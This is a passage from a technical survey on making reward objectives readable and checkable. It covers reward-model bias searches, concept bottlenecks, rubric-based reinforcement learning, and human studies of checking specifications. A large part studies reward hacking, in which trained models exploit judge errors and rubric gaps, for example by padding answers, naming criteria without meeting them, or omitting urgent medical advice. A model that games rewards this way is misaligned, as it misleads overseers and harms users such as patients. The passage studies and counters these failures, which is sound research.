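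Wang and colleagues search for biases directly. A language model looks at answers and their scores and proposes attributes that the reward model might score highly. Other models then rewrite answers with and without each attribute. The search keeps attributes that raise the reward but that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates unfavorably, and tries variations of them. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 replicated on new prompts.

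One of them was new, and so strange that nobody would have put it on a checklist. On questions about politics, the reward model often preferred answers with three spaces between the words. After coming across an answer with a typo, the search tried spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalized, then repeated words, which did no better, and finally extra spaces. The search also led the researchers to test invented details in answers about events that never happened. These details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred such answers only 16% of the time.

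Because the method measures the effect of each attribute directly, its findings are more faithful than a merely plausible explanation, provided the rewriting changes nothing else. But the judge decides what counts as a bias. One of the ten confirmed biases was advising people distressed by a conspiracy theory to talk to a mental health professional, which many people would consider good advice. The search can also miss biases that never appear in the sampled answers. Some biases it does find may not matter in practice. For example, a policy might never produce triple spaces, in which case that bias would do no harm.

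ARGO's rubrics also exposed a fault in a reward model that compares web pages. The rubric put visual design above whether the page worked, and Sodhi and colleagues show a case in which the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons because of its better layout. The rubric for the ordinary users' reward model gave credit for concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them, and for accepting the user's premise, which is a mild form of the flattery that developers already knew about. Because the rubrics match the reward model on only about three pairs in four, an inspector has to confirm each suspicion on the reward model itself, as Sodhi and colleagues did with the web page. They have not yet shown that deleting a bad criterion from a rubric and training on the result would produce a better policy.

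### Passing the reward through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* builds part of the explanation into the model. The network first scores an answer on a list of named concepts, and the reward may depend on the answer only through those scores. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, define the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

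$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the score on concept $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability.

Suppose that answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for helpfulness, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A network computes the weight of each score from the prompt. If it gives correctness a weight of 3 and helpfulness a weight of 1 for a medical question, A wins by 3.1 to 2.4. If it gives them weights of 0.5 and 2 for a birthday poem request, B wins by 2.05 to 1.25. An inspector can see which concepts decided the outcome for any one prompt, but there is no single list of weights to approve in advance.

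Laguna and colleagues tested the model on UltraFeedback, a large collection of answers from 17 language models. GPT-4o supplied the labels by deciding which of two answers was better on each concept. Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the system requested the labels predicted to reduce its uncertainty most. Over five runs, its concept scores became accurate faster than with randomly chosen labels, and it predicted overall preferences about equally well. Because the comparison was between ways of choosing labels, it does not show how much accuracy the bottleneck loses relative to an ordinary reward model.

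Such a model can fail to capture the intended objective if a concept is missing. For example, none of the ten concepts covers originality, so a policy that optimises this reward may write stale poems, much as the recommender sacrificed diversity.

The network may make up for a missing concept, such as originality, by including it in the score for another. It learns the concepts and the overall preferences at the same time, and a coherence label records only which of two poems is more coherent, not by how much. The network can therefore give an original poem an especially high coherence score, which still fits the label and better predicts what people prefer. Researchers call this *leakage*. It makes the model more accurate, but the "coherence" score now also reflects originality, and someone reading the weights can't tell this.

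Laguna and colleagues found a related problem with the representations underlying the concepts. When these came from language models that had probably seen UltraFeedback during pretraining, the concepts were already strongly correlated, and training on concept labels brought no further improvement. They therefore used Llama 2, which predates the dataset, and warn against relying blindly on such representations.

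An inspector could look for leakage with edits like those He and colleagues use. If replacing a cliché with a fresh image raises a poem's coherence score without making the poem more coherent, the score measures something other than coherence.

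## Written principles and rubrics as objectives for language models

A concept bottleneck names the scores that a network has learned. Developers can also write the whole objective in sentences and have a language model, called the *judge*, decide whether an answer meets them. Sentences can describe anything people have words for, including tact and honesty, so they can express many more objectives than trees or formulas over measured features can. But a sentence can't compute a reward by itself, so the reward depends on how the judge interprets the sentence.

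### Compressing preferences into principles

In constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a language model compares answers according to a list of written principles, the *constitution*, and developers train on its choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this. They start from choices that people have already made and look for a short constitution that reproduces them:

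$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\;p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |c|\le n.$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices model $M$ makes when following constitution $c$. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. Because agreement depends on $M$, the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

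The algorithm has five steps. First, a language model suggests principles that would explain the choice in each pair of answers, such as preferring the more polite answer. The algorithm then clusters these suggestions by meaning and draws one at random from each cluster. Next, the model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first answer, the second or neither. Finally, the algorithm discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes, and keeps the top $n$.

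Suppose there are 65 pairs, and a principle about politeness applies to 40 of them and is right on 28. Its net score is 28 − 12 = 16. A principle about sending people with chest pain to hospital might be right on all five pairs it applies to, but the algorithm drops it because it applies to less than 10% of the pairs. This limit excludes rules that fit a few pairs by accident, but it also excludes rules for rare emergencies, which may matter more than politeness.

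Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers with choices from four people for each pair. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 pairs and applied them to 65 others. It agreed with people's real choices about as often with a constitution as without one. The researchers then reversed every choice. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. When they used 324 pairs to write the constitutions and 324 to test them, it agreed with 34% without a constitution and 61% with one.

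The result on the real choices is weak evidence that the principles explain them, because GPT-4o would have made most of the same choices anyway. On the reversed choices, which are a harder test, the constitution clearly helped, but GPT-4o still got about a third of the pairs wrong, compared with half for guessing. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing with the same constitutions. Claude models followed one of these constitutions better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, though with some loss of accuracy.

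Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution loses information and that several different ones may fit the same data. The same ambiguity arises when features always occur together. For example, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more thorough answer" might match nearly the same preferences, but training on them would produce very different models.

### Scoring one answer with a rubric

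A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, usually specific to one prompt, with a weight for each. The judge reads an answer and returns a yes or no for every criterion. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge considers criterion $k$ met and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight, the usual reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Rubrics can also list faults, and an answer receives a fault's weight when the judge finds that the fault is absent. Most of the experiments below train on this reward with an algorithm called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

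*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example of a real rubric. A patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The last four criteria below come from that rubric, with their weights, and the first is invented to complete the example:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get urgent care in person | 10 | yes | no |
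| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | yes | yes |
| Avoids a single certain diagnosis | 9 | yes | yes |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | no | yes |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common | 7 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 29/44 = 0.66 | 34/44 = 0.77 |

The long answer scores higher, although it never tells a person who may be bleeding internally to see a doctor. It loses 10 points for this but earns 15 for repeating what the patient said and mentioning whiplash. Doubling the weight of the urgent-care criterion would reverse the order, giving the short answer 0.72 and the long one 0.63. But the full rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, so a criterion with a weight of 10 accounts for only about 4% of the reward.

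### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A model can score well with poor answers, either because the judge gives undeserved credit or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two causes separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics. For each field, they trained it once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), under otherwise identical settings. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, graded the same answers on the same rubrics. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the judge.

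Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the judge had newly begun to count as met. They then calculated how much of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Field and judge | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | New credit that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend |
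| Science, weak | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, much as happens when a policy overoptimises a neural reward model. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physicians' criteria, the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Training with even the weak judge therefore helped, but most of the later training was wasted or harmful. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in wrong credit.

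Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. They sorted them into three kinds, each about a third of the total. In the first, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by giving two symptoms when three were required. In the second, the answer only implied what the judge counted as stated. In the third, the answer made a related point instead of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

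The panel can be wrong too. Judged against medical experts' verdicts, its members had F1 scores of 80 to 81 out of 100, which made them about as accurate as the strong judge. The weak judge scored 76. The estimates of wrong credit are cautious because they count only unanimous rejections, but the three members may make the same mistakes.

The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, collected its answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became once the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. Within each run, its size correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, while the judge's own score showed no sign of a problem.

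To find gaps in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel did this once with the rubrics and once without. On 432 prompts, both comparisons produced a majority winner. The trained model won 373 of these with the rubric and only 77 without it. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

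| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel in the comparison without rubrics also had written instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. The result therefore shows a conflict between the rubrics and these instructions. The instructions are probably closer to what a patient wants, but no patients or doctors took part in this comparison.

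Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward adding material and hardly penalise mistakes. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, and only 9% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the model met more of the first kind (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Accuracy and brevity seem to have declined, as the omitted attributes do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems.

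HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of prompts also differ in other ways. The researchers call their evidence correlational, and they trained only one model per setting. They did not run the more direct test of adding penalties to the rubrics and retraining.

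### Is the sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal but attributes much of it to how the criteria are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* uses the criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* uses general criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One of these requires that verbose text not distract the user from an emergency referral. Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

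The researchers measured the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, so a model that did both would still gain.

The proposed change, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all of its criteria hold:

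$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}.$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. In the car accident example, one could group the criteria for urgent care and the warning signs, group those for the accident and whiplash, and leave the diagnosis criterion on its own. The short answer still scores 0.66, but the long one loses its credit for the warning signs and drops to 0.55, so the short answer now correctly ranks higher.

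ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph, ending with a condition under which the whole group fails, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent. To find out which change mattered, the researchers trained models on several variants, with three runs for each:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
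| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on staying in scope | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

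Shorter answers and better weights hardly helped, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. A penalty for departing from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. Summing the criteria therefore seems to cause part of the damage in medicine.

However, adding one missing criterion to the plain sum helped almost as much as grouping did, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. The new criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The physicians' criteria measure something close to this, so some improvement is unsurprising. Grouping and the new criterion work better together than separately, so incomplete rubrics and the plain sum probably both contribute to the problem.

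None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Credit still adds up across groups, so an answer can make up for missing one group by doing well on others. Whoever defines the groups also decides how much each failure lowers the score. In the real rubric for the car accident, recognising the emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233 and discussing possible causes has 118. An answer that fails only the emergency group scores 0.75, while one that fails only the group on causes scores 0.49.

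A simpler method did better on appropriateness. Fine-tuning the model to imitate published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and produced coverage about equal to ProRubric's. Choosing the best of six answers optimizes for rubric score much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do. But the fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on two multiple-choice tests in medicine and science by more than 5 points each.

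Results outside medicine were mixed. On a different set of general criteria, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

The weighted sum is also the easiest of these rewards to audit, because a reader can work out how many small points outweigh a large one. When the judge gives one overall score instead, readers can't see how it weighed the criteria against each other. The overall-score variant did about as well as ProRubric, so here a less readable way of combining the criteria produced better behaviour than the weighted sum.

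### Dropping, repairing and adapting criteria

The simplest remedy makes the rubric a moving target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt faced the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. A model that starts every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" gains nothing from it whenever that criterion is missing. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate test prompts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, its scores were:

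| Criteria left out | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none.

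Many rubrics contain near-duplicates. If two criteria require the same thing and dropout removes each independently half the time, at least one remains three quarters of the time and keeps rewarding the same trick. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together. But over many steps, dropout leaves the relative weights of the criteria about the same, so it cannot add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

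Another remedy is to look for missing criteria before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a deliberate fault. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would also pass an answer that places Paris in Asia. If a second model confirms that the fault is serious, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

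The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing a faulty answer, the figure was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, which helps anyone who has to read them.

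Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one benchmark that corrects for length, this training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%. The best rival reached 22.8%. The researchers call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, but they did not track whether the judge's scores diverged from a stronger judge's during training.

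Some faults in a rubric appear only as the model changes, so the rubric has to be updated during training. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) pauses training at intervals to give more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails and to reword ambiguous ones. A new wording must agree better with a reference panel on held-out answers and keep the original requirement. The judge also scores each criterion on whether the answer fulfils it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest of these three scores is used.

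On PubMedQA, a test about medical research, this raised accuracy by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three small models, compared with GRPO and a fixed judge. Much of this gain may not come from the rubrics, because the best of the other training algorithms came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric on the same test. Fan and Yoon also ran each setting only once.

Adapting a rubric also makes it harder to audit. During training on HealthBench, the method revised 4,727 of 10,448 criteria, so an inspector who had approved the original text would have to review those changes. Reading only the final version would not be enough, because what the model learned depended on the whole sequence of versions. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on the final rubrics alone, it gained only 5% as much on HealthBench's hard questions as the model trained with the changing rubrics.

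### The judge is part of the objective

The reward formula contains the judge's verdicts $g_k$, not the rubric sentences that an inspector reads. Each verdict comes from a neural network with billions of parameters that takes the sentence as one of its inputs, so replacing the judge changes the objective even if the rubric stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used the same rubric text, weights and training settings with both judges. The model's overall rating, given without a rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one.

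Fan and Yoon tested whether verdicts depend on what a criterion says. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and left the required content in place, the two graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. So the required content did affect the verdicts, but much less than a reader of the rubric would expect.

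In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model's answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it full credit. Someone inspecting the rubric would rightly approve this criterion, because nothing is wrong with its wording. But as long as the judge gives the same credit for mentioning regional differences as for asking where the patient lives, training does not favour answers that ask.

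An engineer can check the tracked points in FLORA's reward programs by measuring where the handle is. For a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly", the only check is another reader's opinion, and readers differ. On HealthBench's general criteria, the main judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had an agreement score of 0.62 with physicians, while the average physician scored only 0.65 with other physicians. Some of the uncertainty therefore comes from the language itself, and a better judge would not remove it.

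Judges can also disagree about whether training improved the model. Without seeing a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained with ProRubric in 33% of the medical comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%.

An inspector can still learn a good deal by testing the judge together with the text, and could do so with edits like those RewardExplainer makes to test neural reward models. These tests need repeating during training because the model keeps producing new kinds of answers, and because a growing share of the credit the weak judges gave was wrong as training went on.

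## How well people can check an objective they can read

Kalra and Brown noticed that their CartPole tree had no boundary for the track, and other specialists have found faults in reward programs by reading them. But these specialists knew the tasks well and were looking for faults. Experiments with other readers are less encouraging, at least when the readers have only the text of the objective.

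### Does this formula guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues tested how well 62 people could check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it takes a flag and brings it home without running into a red agent, and the red agents never move. In each of 30 cases, participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfies it wins, whether it allowed plans that lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They earned $0.67 for each correct answer, with $25 extra for the highest score.

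On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. Random guessing among the three answers would be right about 33% of the time. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every case without reading it would have scored about 50%. This comparison is a little harsh, because participants who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got no credit, even though in practice their rejection would still have stopped it.

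The direction of the errors is more worrying than their number. Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Someone who checks objectives this way is likely to approve the faulty ones that the check is meant to catch.

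Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, though none had more than 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were no longer than a paragraph and much shorter than anything in a real system.

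Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Participants with greater familiarity tended to score slightly higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). But these 13 were very confident whether their answers were right or wrong, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which approvals to trust.

Siu and colleagues also checked what evidence other researchers had for calling such formulas interpretable. They searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that claimed people could understand the formulas. Three cited social science research in support, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

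### Building examples before answering

Students often learn more by working through a problem than by reading about it, and in 2024 Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues tested whether this also helps people inspect specifications. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps and never come within one space of a red player. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

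One group only read each specification. The other two had to draw trajectories that satisfied it before answering. They needed three winning trajectories to call the specification valid, or one losing trajectory to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software rejected any trajectory that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
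| Drawing examples | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Drawing examples, with feedback from software | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

The accuracy figures exclude the people who gave up and four others who took part while thinking aloud. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing examples roughly doubled the time people spent and may not have helped them. The overall accuracy of 65% is also not clearly an improvement on the 45% in the first study, because guesses were more likely to be right with two possible answers than with the first study's three, and the games and specifications were different.

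The approval bias did not clearly recur. People judged valid and invalid specifications correctly at rates that did not differ significantly, perhaps because rejecting a specification required only one example while approving it required three. But the trajectories people drew suggest that some correct rejections were lucky. Without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification they were meant to satisfy. When a specification allowed a loss, people who answered correctly were less likely to have drawn permitted trajectories than people who answered wrongly. Some of those who answered correctly had apparently rejected a bad specification because of a losing trajectory that it ruled out.

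The people who wrongly approved had found three winning trajectories, as the instructions required, but no number of winning trajectories can prove that there isn't a losing one. One participant took a more promising approach by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

Temporal logic is unusually difficult, so people might do better with a simple weighted sum. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The researchers chose the flats so that the two models' rounded predictions were the same in all but one case, so any difference in behaviour came from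 how they presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, which is a common test of interpretability. But people didn't follow its predictions any more closely than those of the eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who saw only a black box. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States. For a less unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the size of the correction did not differ significantly between the two groups.

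The next two experiments suggest that overload was the cause. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out the unusual flats, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People had probably been so busy with the arithmetic that they overlooked the three bathrooms.

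These participants were estimating prices, and nobody asked them to approve or reject the model. Still, the error was one of only two weights, both visible, and an inspector who reads a learned objective can miss an error in the same way. The remedy is encouraging because it takes little effort. A person or program has to show the inspector the unusual cases in which the objective is most likely to go wrong.

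### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave people more help of this kind. Their 11 participants were reinforcement learning practitioners who worked on a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each reward function is a weighted sum of whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Participants received an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions.

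When they saw only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and more than half of the participants did no better than that. When they also saw each reward function's *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, they were right 93% of the time. Without ties, the coefficient is

$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way}-\text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

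Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a reward function for driving that assigns 10 to a successful trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages $0.9\times 10-0.1\times 50=4$, so the reward function ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The three outcomes and this driver make six pairs, and the reward function ranks five of them as most people would. Its coefficient is therefore $(5-1)/6\approx 0.67$, which shows a disagreement that few readers would notice from the numbers 10, 0 and −50.

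This is good evidence for giving inspectors a score but weak evidence for making objectives readable, because the coefficient depends only on each trajectory's total reward. Engineers could calculate it just as easily for a neural reward model. The conditions also favoured the score, because the researchers had produced the "expert" ranking from the true measure of success and had chosen trajectories with varied behaviour. The faulty CartPole tree could have received a perfect score if none of the ranked trajectories had started at the edge of the track.

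Three of the 11 participants chose correctly every time by reading alone. Reading evidently works for some specialists on a problem this small, but 11 participants are too few to estimate how common such specialists are.

### Reading a rule and foreseeing what it allows

People without a background in logic can learn to read temporal logic, if they only have to say what a formula means. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for finding video clips of an agent driving on a simulated motorway. Users fill in drop-down menus, for example to ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4, and the software translates these choices into a temporal logic formula. After about ten minutes of training, 40 such people matched queries with clips and written descriptions, choosing from four possible answers to each question. About 90% answered correctly on four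 of the six questions, and most errors came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or from misreading constraints on the middle of a clip.

The results of these studies look less contradictory next to the tasks:

| Study | Task | Guessing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amitai and colleagues | Match a query with a clip or description | 25% | About 90% on four of six questions |
| Siu and colleagues, 2023 | Decide whether every permitted plan wins | 33% | 45% |
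| Siu and colleagues, 2024 | Decide whether every permitted plan wins | 50% | 65% |
| Muslimani and colleagues | Choose the better reward function by reading | 50% | 65% |
| Muslimani and colleagues | The same choice with an alignment score | 50% | 93% |

To match a query with a clip, a person compares one rule with one sequence of events. To approve an objective, they have to consider every sequence that it permits. Suppose that a specification for Hurley's robot reads

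$$\mathbf G_{[0,20]}(d\ge 2)\;\wedge\;\mathbf F_{[0,30]}\,\text{goal},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest red player. It requires the robot to keep its distance for 20 steps and to reach the goal within 30. Each half is easy to understand, and most trajectories that come to mind satisfy it and win. But the robot may walk up to a red player at step 25 and then go on to the goal. A reader has to think of this case without any prompt from the formula, which is silent about steps 21 to 30. With four possible moves at each step, the robot has about $10^{18}$ ways to spend 30 steps, so trying them one by one is hopeless.

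Older results fit this explanation. In one study that Siu and colleagues cite, university students correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in the specification language Z, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data on people trained in linear temporal logic, who judged whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. These people were right more often than the participants in the capture-the-flag study, but they too had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

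To check a reward function, unlike a formula, the reader must also work out which of the permitted behaviours scores highest. Anyone can see from the five-line jet program that flying below 50 metres loses 100 points. To see that diving is still worthwhile, the reader has to think of the diving flight, score it and compare it with another flight.

Participants in the experiments knew exactly what counted as a win, which made their job easier than that of a real inspector, who may have only a rough idea of what people want. But the job was also harder than it would be in practice, because most participants were new to the task, worked alone and had at most a few minutes per specification. A trained team with a week would probably do better, but none of these studies measured how much better.

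### Checks by software

Software can search through permitted behaviour far faster than people can, and a specification only has to be exact for software to check it. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) points out that a formal specification has an exact meaning, so it can be analysed rigorously, while ordinary language is ambiguous. Siu complained to MIT News that researchers confuse this exactness with being understandable to people.

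The simplest check takes a learned formula $\varphi$ and a requirement $\psi$ that it should guarantee, and looks for a trajectory that satisfies

$$\varphi\wedge\neg\psi.$$

For the robot, $\psi$ could be "never come within one space of a red player during the 30 steps". A model checker would return a trajectory in which the robot gets caught at step 25. If it found none, that would prove that the formula guarantees the requirement, provided the model of the game is right. An engineer could similarly check a short reward program by asking a solver for two flights in which the one that dips below 50 metres scores higher. Solvers can sometimes answer such questions about neural networks too, but they take much longer, as they did in Bastani and colleagues' tests on Pong.

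A program could have checked every case in both studies by Siu and colleagues, since winning had an exact definition. The researchers used the game to stand in for intentions that are harder to write down, such as watching out for cyclists. Somebody who could write the whole intended objective as $\psi$ would not need to learn $\varphi$ from data, but a partial requirement is often much easier to write. The requirement "never collide" specifies little about how to chase another jet, but it is enough to show that a reward that is highest at a distance of zero is wrong.

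When nobody can write the requirement, software can still find the cases that a person should look at. Suppose that a learner cannot decide between two formulas, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$. A solver looks for a trajectory on which they disagree,

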